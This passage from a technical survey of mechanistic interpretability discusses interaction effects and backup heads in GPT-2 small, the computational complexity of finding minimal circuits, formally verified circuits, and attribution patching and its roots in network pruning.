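Unit A in the small example network was sufficient but not necessary, with a drop of 0 and a recovery of 1. INT(A) is therefore −1, whereas I(A, B) was +1, because INT counts the parts that keep their original values. A negative INT means the rest of the model can at least partly compensate for losing the unit, while a positive INT means the unit contributes more when the rest of the model has its original values.

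Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated these quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using sentences with unrelated names as the contrast. Here are five of the heads (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0):

| Head | Role | Drop | Recovery | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
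| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

Restoring L9H9 recovers more of the behaviour than restoring any other head, but ablating it reduces the behaviour by only about a ninth of that amount. L9H6 ranks second of the 144 heads by recovery and 142nd by drop, so someone who looked only at drops would conclude that this head, one of the three name movers, harms the task. Recoveries mislead for other heads. The two largest drops come from ablating L8H6 and L5H5, but restoring either one alone recovers almost nothing, because each is part of a chain whose other parts are still missing.

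The agreement between the two rankings depends heavily on the prompts. For subject–verb agreement, where the contrasting prompt changes one word from singular to plural, their rank correlation was 0.996. For the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with unrelated names was 0.15. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

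A formula explains why similar prompts give similar rankings:

INT(u) = δᵤᵀ H δᵣ

Here δᵤ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δᵣ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head. H contains the metric's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore small when the prompts are nearly alike, and zero when everything after the head is linear.

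INT was also essentially zero throughout 99 of 129 transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into network weights. Researchers use compiled networks to test methods for finding circuits because they already know the correct circuits. A method that ignores interactions could pass such a test and still fail on a trained network.

Always choosing nearly identical prompts to avoid the problem can leave some heads almost untested. For example, swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both sentences, so it hardly tests the heads that detect repetition. When heads are ranked by drop, L5H5 is second if the contrast uses unrelated names but falls outside the top 26 if it swaps them.

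### Ablating groups and pairs

Ablating all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the effects were additive, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from ablating the 26 heads alone. This was also true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

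Individual pairs of heads also interact. Ablating L5H5 reduces performance by 1.08 and ablating L8H6 reduces it by 1.21, but ablating both reduces it by only 1.79, because L8H6 depends on information that L5H5 helps provide. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that it relies on. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.50 for this pair to a negligible −0.004.

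All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. The largest was +0.63, between L8H6 and L10H7. Ablating L10H7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 when L8H6 is intact, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is also ablated. Much of L10H7's harm depends on L8H6, so the interaction is positive even though neither head is a backup for the other.

Overlaps also occur outside the IOI task. On Greater-Than, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small reduces performance by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 reduces it by 0.517. Ablating both reduces it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

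Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove them. INT takes little enough compute for this, with two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 290 runs for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. A large value indicates that the head's score depends on the rest of the model, and the sign gives a hint about the head's role. But INT combines the head's interactions with everything else in the network into one value. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive values, although one helps with the task and the other harms it. Finding out which heads are responsible still takes joint ablations, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that INT can guide such a search but not replace it.

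### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads with a method they call conditional co-ablation. They measure each head's effect with a set S of main heads intact and again with S ablated, then rank the heads by how much their effects grew.

The growth is the sum of all interactions between a head u and one or more heads in S, because subtracting D(S) and D(u) from D(S and u) removes the others. With the three name movers as S, each candidate has seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Measuring them separately would require ablating the candidate with every subset of the name movers, not just with none or all of them.

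Measurements of individual units in the intact model cannot reveal a fully dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small construction:

y = q + (1 − q) × b

The value of q is 1 while the main heads are in place and 0 once they are ablated. The activation of a backup is b, and n, which does not appear in the formula, is the activation of an irrelevant unit. Suppose that b and n are both 1. In the intact network, y is 1 whatever b is, so ablating either unit alone has no effect. The gradient for b is 1 − q, which is 0, and the gradient for n is also 0. Any score based only on a unit's own activation, its gradient and the drop in output when it alone is ablated must therefore be the same for both units. After the main heads are ablated, y equals b, so the backup produces the entire output while the irrelevant unit still has no effect.

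GPT-2's backup heads are not completely dormant, so scores from the intact model contain a little information about them. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight documented backups ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Attribution patching (AtP) uses a gradient to estimate the drop from ablating a single head, and AtP* refines it.

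| Score | When measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP | Intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP | Both | 0.911 |
| Growth, pair interactions only | Both | 0.927 |
| Growth, all interactions | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's importance before and after the removal. Measuring only after the removal does less well, because heads that were important all along still rank near the top. Including interactions among three or more heads added little accuracy here, but it required fewer runs. Measuring the pair interactions separately took 567 runs per prompt, about twice as many as conditional co-ablation.

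Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were in the method's top eight. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups after ablating the same three name movers. As a check, Gong and colleagues chose five likely backups without ablating anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

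The proof also does not rule out scores that compare heads within the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 for identifying the documented backup heads.

The backup heads matter more when the name movers are ablated too. On these prompts the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from ablating each head separately.

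The method depends heavily on the choice of S. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads at a similar depth whose ablation did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. An incomplete set was less of a problem, since one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. An experimenter who doesn't know where to start could therefore try each head in turn as S, which requires ablating every pair of heads. That search would miss backups that respond only after several heads have been ablated, and an experimenter without labels would still have to work out which starting heads had given meaningful results.

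Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker, because nobody has documented their backups in the same way. Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with a separate measure of how much it repaired. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but averaged only 0.12. In eight other language models, they ablated the main heads for repeating a sequence, along with ten more heads chosen by various methods. Averaged over model families, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 6.7 times as much damage as random ones, while those chosen by AtP*, which used only the intact model, caused 6.9 times as much.

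### Backups that show little growth

If a head is a backup for the name movers, ablating it should have a larger effect once they are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no such increase for three of the eight documented backups. The effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 on the logit difference changed by less than 0.02, although Wang and colleagues had described all three as behaving like name movers. Across the eight heads, the growth in effect totals 1.06, of which L11H2 accounts for 0.60 and L10H2 for 0.26. L11H2, the head that mostly copies the wrong name, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed.

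This is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.941. If three of the eight backup heads had ranked in the middle of the list, the AUC could not have been higher than about 0.81. So at least some of those three must have grown by Gong and colleagues' measure.

That measure is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Conditional co-ablation scores a head by the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability that the intact model gives it, rather than by the logit difference. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of this variance lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head's effect on the output as a whole can therefore grow a lot while its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

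The original selection of backup heads may also have been looser than the name suggests. Wang and colleagues required a head's direct effect to be large enough after the knockout but didn't require it to have increased, so a head that had always contributed the same amount could qualify. They also measured only the direct effect, which excludes paths through other heads, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect. If the remaining backups compensate for L10H10 when it is ablated, its total effect could stay small even though its direct effect had grown.

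The replacement values also differ, but they probably matter less. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from individual sentences of that kind, and Gong and colleagues used zeros. Gong and colleagues' AUC rose to 0.983 when they held fixed the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe, which might make zero ablation exaggerate growth. The AUC was also above 0.94 with mean and resample ablation. Their resampled values came from ordinary IOI sentences, so this doesn't quite reproduce Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment. Scoring the eight heads with both measures, on the same prompts and with the same replacement values, would show how much each difference contributes.

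### Triples of features in a model of cells

Few researchers have measured three-way interactions individually. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) did so in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The units were features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many parts, each intended to represent one concept, such as a stage of cell division.

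For each of eight triples of features, Kendiukhov ablated all seven possible combinations, using 200 cells per triple, and measured how features in a later layer responded. For the seven triples whose features came from a single biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the single effects. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found a ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of the 5,000 responses to the triples and larger in only seven responses.

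Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated, and that the model has no logic gates requiring several of these features at once, but the evidence for both conclusions is weak. As the earlier examples showed, ablating two units together causes a smaller drop than the sum of the single drops when the network needs both units, and a larger drop when either unit is enough. Kendiukhov found almost no joint effects larger than the sum, which is evidence against hidden backups among the tested features but not against gates that need several features together.

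The fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples doesn't show that redundancy deepens, because the overlap between pairs would by itself lower the ratio further. If every pair has a ratio of r and there is no three-way interaction, the joint drop of a triple is the sum of the three pair drops minus the sum of the three single drops. This gives a ratio of 2r − 1, which is 0.48 for r = 0.74. In all eight triples, the measured ratio was higher than the pairs predict, by about 0.03 to 0.15. These are averages of ratios, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the three-way interactions partly cancel the overlap between pairs.

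Eight triples are also a very small sample, since a single layer of Geneformer has 4,065 active features, which form about 11 billion triples. The 5,000 responses all come from the same eight sets of ablations, in cells from one cell line. Four of the seven larger-than-additive responses came from the only triple that combined two pathways, so such effects may be more common among combinations of features that Kendiukhov did not test.

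## When an exact answer can avoid testing every combination

Kendiukhov ablated eight of about 11 billion possible feature triples. Exact conclusions about the rest require either an assumption about how the features interact or access to the network's weights.

### Seeing only the outputs

Suppose an experimenter can ablate any subset of a network's n units and measure the metric, but can't see the weights. Learning for certain how much the metric drops for every subset then takes all 2ⁿ runs. If the experimenter skips one subset, S, a second network could give the same metric for every other subset and a different one for S, so the results can't show which network the experimenter has. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't help, because both networks would lead to the same choices.

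The two networks can be almost identical. Suppose three units have activations of 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. An additional neuron, ReLU(h2 − h1 − h3), outputs 1 if the experimenter ablates exactly h1 and h3, and 0 otherwise. Adding its output to the metric changes one of the eight results. A similar neuron exists for any combination of ablations, however many units there are, so knowing that the network is small isn't enough to avoid testing every combination.

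To save runs, the experimenter has to assume something that rules out the second network. The table shows how many runs some assumptions save with 30 units.

| Assumption | Runs for n units | Runs for 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ⁿ | 1,073,741,824 |
| Two halves that don't interact with each other | 2 × 2^(n/2) − 1 | 65,535 |
| No interactions above triples | 1 + n + pairs + triples | 4,526 |
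| No interactions above pairs | 1 + n + pairs | 466 |
| Additivity | n + 1 | 31 |
| Interchangeable units, so that only the number ablated matters | n + 1 | 31 |

If there are no interactions above order k, the unknowns are the intact network's metric and the interactions among up to k units. Each run gives one equation, so the experimenter needs at least as many runs as unknowns. Ablating every set of up to k units provides exactly that many. The experimenter can also need fewer runs if only a few interactions are assumed to be non-zero, even without knowing which ones.

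One run can refute any of these assumptions, but confirming one from outputs alone requires testing every combination. Without all those runs, the evidence has to come from the network's structure. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that a proof of symmetry or a known division into separate parts can make exact checks fast, though finding and validating that structure takes extra work.

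### Deleting one unit at a time

Often the experimenter doesn't need to know the drop for every combination, only a small set of features or units that is enough to produce the result. Such a set is easy to find if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the prediction. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*. A student's score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional research project if that is higher. Marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. The problem is to find which of these marks are enough to guarantee the A.

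The algorithm frees one mark at a time and checks the grade at the lowest and highest values. With 0 for the quiz, the score would fall to 6.5, a C, so the quiz mark has to stay fixed. With 0 for the exam, it would fall to 3.5, an E, so the exam mark stays fixed too. With 0 for homework, the score would be 9, still an A, so the homework mark can vary, and so can the project mark. Eight calls to the classifier are therefore enough to show that the quiz and exam marks guarantee the A. Because the classifier is monotonic, checking the two extremes covers every value in between. Without monotonicity, testing every combination of even just the whole-number marks would take 14,641 calls.

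The same approach can find circuits. A circuit is faithful if it behaves enough like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Here monotonicity means that adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The algorithm starts with the whole network and tries deleting each unit once, restoring it if the remaining units are no longer faithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that under monotonicity the final circuit can't contain a smaller faithful one. Suppose it did, and let u be a unit in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the algorithm tried deleting u, the remaining units included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful and the algorithm would have deleted u.

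Without monotonicity, this method can get stuck. Hadad and colleagues give the example of three units that together output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1. Deleting any one of them changes the output, but deleting both ReLU units doesn't. GPT-2 small isn't monotonic on the IOI task either, since ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only those in the circuit.

Even with monotonicity, the final circuit may not be the smallest one in the network. Suppose any 16 of 30 units are enough, no 14 are, and exactly one set of 15 works. Deleting units one at a time will usually stop at 16. Finding the set of 15 could take 155 million tests, one for each set of that size.

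Hadad and colleagues compare four standards of minimality on a network whose output is the XOR of six units. Unit v1 copies input x2, v2 and v3 copy x1, v4 and v5 each compute x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2.

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Tests for n units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting some particular unit breaks it | v1 to v5 | About log₂ n |
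| Locally minimal | Deleting any single unit breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | Up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of units breaks it | v2, v4 | n, if monotonic |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer units | v1 | Up to 2ⁿ |

The quasi-minimal standard comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), which finds such circuits by binary search. Each test ablates some number of units from the top of a list. The network is faithful with no units ablated and unfaithful with all of them ablated, so somewhere in the list ablating one more unit breaks faithfulness. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in only 16 tests for the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small. This identifies one unit that the remaining circuit needs, but most of the circuit's other units may be unnecessary.

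### Whether the weights help

The proof that all 2ⁿ runs are necessary doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights, because the weights determine every result. In the small network with units A and B, the redundancy is visible in the formula y = min(1, A + B), so no runs are needed. But a method that works on every network would have to solve some very hard problems.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A yes/no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, one run can check a claim that ablating five particular neurons changes the output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. The results below assume, as most computer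 scientists do, that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

Three other classes matter here:

- **coNP-complete** problems are the mirror image, where a "no" is easy to check. One counterexample shows that a set of features doesn't guarantee the prediction, but a "yes" has to rule out every counterexample.
- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete** problems combine the two difficulties. They ask whether there is a set that works against every possible counterexample, so even checking a proposed set is hard.
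- **#P-complete** problems ask how many solutions there are.

These problems arise in neural networks because neurons can act as logic gates. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate when a and b are each 0 or 1. A network of modest size can therefore encode a difficult logic puzzle, and finding an input that switches on its output requires solving the puzzle, even if every weight is known.

### Explaining one prediction

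*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares questions about yes/no features across three types of model, including decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees, and perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
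| Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are some k features enough to guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set of features enough? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs give a 1? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For the red, round, unstriped object in the earlier example, flipping the output takes two changes, such as removing both red and round. "Round" alone guarantees the output, and three of the four red objects give a 1. In a perceptron, each feature adds separately to the sum, so sorting the features by the size of their effect is enough to find the fewest changes that flip the output and the fewest features that guarantee it. Counting the combinations that give a 1 is still hard because many different combinations can reach the threshold.

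El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) prove in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* that, if neurons switch abruptly from 0 to 1, monotonicity doesn't make it easy to find the smallest set of features whose change alters the prediction. Such a network can represent the problem of choosing the smallest team that has every skill a job requires. Each input stands for a person, and each hidden neuron stands for a skill and switches on if anyone chosen has it. The output switches on when all the skills are present. Finding the smallest set of inputs that switches on the output is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete.

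El Harzli and colleagues also state that a greedy algorithm solves the problem quickly when the activation functions are continuous, like ReLU. This can't be right in general. Suppose a network's score is 2 × ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) + ReLU(*c*), all three inputs start at 0, and the prediction changes when the score reaches 2. Switching on *a* and *b* is enough to change the prediction. A greedy algorithm starts with *c*, the only input that has any effect alone, and then needs both *a* and *b* as well. The proof depends on a lemma that changing one feature preserves the ranking of the others, but in this example, switching on *a* moves *b* from below *c* to above it.

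A better algorithm could not make the claim true either. Let each input be a person, and give each pair of friends a neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), so that the score counts the friendships among the people switched on. A group of k people reaches a score of k(k − 1)/2 exactly when they are all friends with one another, and deciding whether such a group exists is also NP-complete. The algorithm may still find small sets in practice, as it usually did in El Harzli and colleagues' experiments with up to 276 features, but it can't guarantee the smallest.

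### Averages over a dataset

Explaining a model's average behaviour can be easier than explaining one prediction. For example, the model outputs 0 for the red, striped object that isn't round. A random object gives the same output with probability 3/8, but a random red object does so with probability only 1/4. Fixing a feature here lowers the probability of a matching output, so monotonicity fails. But averaged over all eight objects, fixing whether the object is red raises that probability from 0.53 to 0.56.

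Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that fixing more features never lowers this average. Deleting features one at a time therefore finds a subset-minimal set, and this is fast for any model that runs quickly if a fixed dataset stands in for all possible inputs. But they also prove that finding a subset-minimal set for a single neural network prediction is NP-hard, even with a fixed dataset.

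The answer for a dataset can differ from the answer for all possible inputs. Simas studied a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Reproducing every prediction over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, required 15 blocks.

Simas got the second answer without trying all those inputs because the classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of values for each block and gives one prediction. The deletion fails if two leaves with different predictions have overlapping ranges on every remaining block, so comparing the leaves is enough to check every input. For a general logic circuit, Simas proves that checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

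### Finding circuits inside the network

Adolfi and colleagues asked similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron. Even for one input, deciding whether ablating at most k neurons can change the output is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether some set of at most k neurons can reproduce the output alone. The second problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the set must work for every input. Counting the sets that work is #P-complete even for one input.

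The difficulty remains even if we limit the network's depth or accept a circuit close to the smallest size. Barceló and colleagues found that some questions are harder for deeper networks, but Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient set of input features is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

A computer can answer some narrower questions quickly. It can find quasi-minimal circuits, and it can find neurons whose activation is above a threshold for every example of a concept and below it for every example in a contrasting set. It can also check whether a behaviour survives every ablation within a small, chosen group of neurons. The time this check takes grows exponentially with the size of the group, but only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. This is why Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small.

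### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues went further than testing circuits on sample inputs. They connected each candidate circuit to a copy of the full network and used a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. The verifier checked that the two outputs stayed close for every input in a small region around the chosen images, not just for the images themselves. Their networks had 8 to 72 units, counting a neuron or an image filter as a unit. Here are the average results with zero ablation:

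| Task | Units in network | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

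The sampling method took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger and held throughout the region. These searches tested each unit once, so they avoided testing all 2⁷² possible circuits in the largest network, but they didn't prove that the circuits were minimal.

Hadad and colleagues' proof of subset-minimality requires monotonicity, which two conditions together guarantee. First, the circuit must stay faithful when the ablated units take any values from a region at least as large as the input region. Second, any values that units can take separately must also be possible together. Ordinary networks can easily violate the second condition, as in Grant and colleagues' example of two neurons whose joint activations stay within a circle.

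With monotonicity, an experimenter can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. A blocking set is a set of units whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set, so the smallest number of units that can meet this requirement is a lower bound on circuit size. In the digit network, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which takes at most 4,991 tests instead of the two billion needed to test every subset. In some cases, the circuit they had found by deletion matched this bound, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

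Finding the fewest units is NP-hard, although modern solvers often handle it well. *FAME* (2026) faces a similar problem when it looks for input features that can vary without changing a prediction. Choosing the largest set that its certificate allows is NP-hard with more than two classes, so for large inputs it chooses greedily. Varying the chosen features is still guaranteed not to change the prediction, but a larger set may exist.

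*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee for larger models, including GPT-2 small and image models as large as ResNet-101. It repeatedly deletes random examples from a dataset, runs an existing circuit-finding method on what remains, and keeps the units or connections that this method chooses consistently. Suppose each example has a 90% chance of deletion. If someone edits five examples, all five are absent from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the samples, so the edits can affect at most 41% of them. A unit chosen in more than 95% of samples would therefore still be chosen in a majority after the edits. This guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that small changes to the dataset won't change the decision about that unit, but not that the circuit is faithful or minimal.

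### From worst cases to trained networks

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Training may never produce the puzzles that the proofs build into the weights. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions about single inputs can be translated into logic problems for which good practical solvers exist.

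Some evidence suggests that trained networks are easier than the worst case. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that greedy deletion rarely missed the true minimal set found by exhaustive enumeration. It also proves that greedy deletion can miss this set only if the network encodes information redundantly. But the comparison is possible only where enumeration is feasible, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that larger networks contain redundancy.

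Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. That is weak evidence that circuits in these networks are inherently hard to find, since a better method might succeed on them. Still, a method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly has to rely on some special property of the network, and its users need to know which. ACDC, an algorithm Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests components one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the model's behaviour. Without monotonicity, it can keep two components that cancel each other out, because removing either one alone would change the output.

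## Attribution patching: estimating every single-unit effect from one gradient

ACDC reruns the model for every part it tests. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) applied it to edges. An edge carries the output of one unit to the input of a later one, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLPs. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the value on one edge with the value from a contrasting prompt, then uses KL divergence to measure how much the output probabilities differ from those of the intact model. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves that edge ablated for the rest of the search.

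On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. One search on the IOI task, with 50 prompts and a coarser division of the model, took eight minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

An ordinary activation-patching sweep is slow because it takes one forward pass per unit. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effects of all the units from a single gradient.

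### Deriving the estimate

Let M(a) be the metric when a unit has activation a and the rest of the network responds as usual. The unit's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the contrasting prompt. Activation patching finds M(a′) by running the network with a′ in place. AtP instead assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

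M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · g

Here g is the gradient of the metric at a. The estimated change in the metric is (a′ − a) · g, and the estimated drop is the same number with the opposite sign:

D(u) ≈ (a − a′) · g

A head's activation is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying each number's change by its gradient and adding the results.

In the small example network, A is 0 for an object with none of the three features, and its gradient is 1. If the contrasting object is red, its A is 1, so the estimated change is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. Copying that value across does raise the output from 0 to 1. The estimate is exact because the output rises in a straight line until it reaches the cap. If the metric curves between the two activations, the estimate will usually be wrong.

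The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and store the gradient for every activation.
4. For each unit, subtract one stored activation from the other and take the dot product with the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt, as here, which estimates drops. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, takes it on the contrasting prompt, which estimates recoveries. The two can be very different, as they were for the name mover L9H9. Estimating both requires a second backward pass.

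### Why one backward pass is enough

A forward pass with one altered unit shows how that unit affects everything later in the network, while a backward pass from one output number computes how everything earlier in the network affects that number.

Suppose unit p feeds two later units, q = p and r = 4p, and the output is y = 2q + 3r. The backward pass first finds the rates for q and r, which are 2 and 3. A small increase in p raises q by the same amount and r by four times as much, so the rate for p is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. This calculation reuses the rates for q and r and includes both routes from p to the output. In a large network, each layer also reuses the rates of the layers after it, so one backward pass gives the rate for every activation. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights and normally discards the rates for activations afterwards.

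This works because the metric is a single number. An experimenter who wanted separate effects on ten different logits would need ten backward passes.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so AtP costs about as much as four forward passes, however many units the experimenter wants to score. The cost of an exact sweep depends on the number of units:

| Units | Forward passes for one prompt | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
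|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.14 seconds |
| Neurons in GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 37 seconds |
| Heads in GPT-2 XL, at each of 100 tokens | 120,000 | 2 minutes |
| Neurons in Chinchilla, at each of 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion | 31 days |

At the same speed, AtP would take about 0.004 seconds in each case, since the arithmetic in the last step takes negligible time. For the heads in GPT-2 XL, this is a 30,000-fold speedup. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because an experimenter could patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads position by position. AtP's running time still grows with the number of prompt pairs, because each pair needs its own passes.

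Dividing the model into smaller units takes almost no extra compute. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, so the experimenter can compare them to see where heads cancel each other out.

### Origins in pruning

Researchers first used the formula for pruning (deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster) and later for interpretability.

In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) sped up image classifiers by calculating a layer's output at only some positions in the image and filling each gap with the nearest calculated value. They chose which positions to skip by estimating how much setting an activation to 0 would change the network's loss, its error on training examples. Their estimate was the size of the activation times its gradient, which is the AtP formula with a′ = 0.

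Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at the same score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They wanted to remove feature maps, the outputs of individual image filters, from the VGG-16 network, which has 4,224 of them. Finding the best set to keep by brute force would take 2^4224 evaluations, a number with 1,272 digits. Removing the least important map at each step is much faster, but measuring importance exactly still takes one evaluation per remaining map at every step, which the gradient score avoids.

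Molchanov and colleagues assumed in their derivation that the maps are independent, though they acknowledged that this isn't true. In their experiments, they removed one map at a time, trained the network a little more and recalculated the scores, so each new score accounted for the maps already removed.

They also explain why the absolute value matters. Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the gradient averages roughly zero across examples. Optimal Brain Damage, an influential pruning method from 1990, omits the first-order term for this reason. But the term is usually not zero on any one example, so its average absolute value is still informative. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values across prompts, because otherwise a unit that helps on some prompts and does harm on others could score close to zero.

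Michel, Levy and Neubig applied a score of this kind to attention heads in 2019, again using zero as the replacement. Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022, using activations from a contrasting prompt instead of zero.

### Scoring edges

Testing edges one by one is even slower than testing units, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Nanda showed that one backward pass is also enough to estimate the effects of all the edges.

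In a transformer, each head or MLP reads a running sum of the outputs of everything before it. Patching an edge means changing one earlier unit's contribution to the sum that one later unit reads, without changing what any other unit reads. Adding 0.01 to a sum has the same effect whichever term it comes from, so every edge into the later unit shares the same gradient. The estimated change is:

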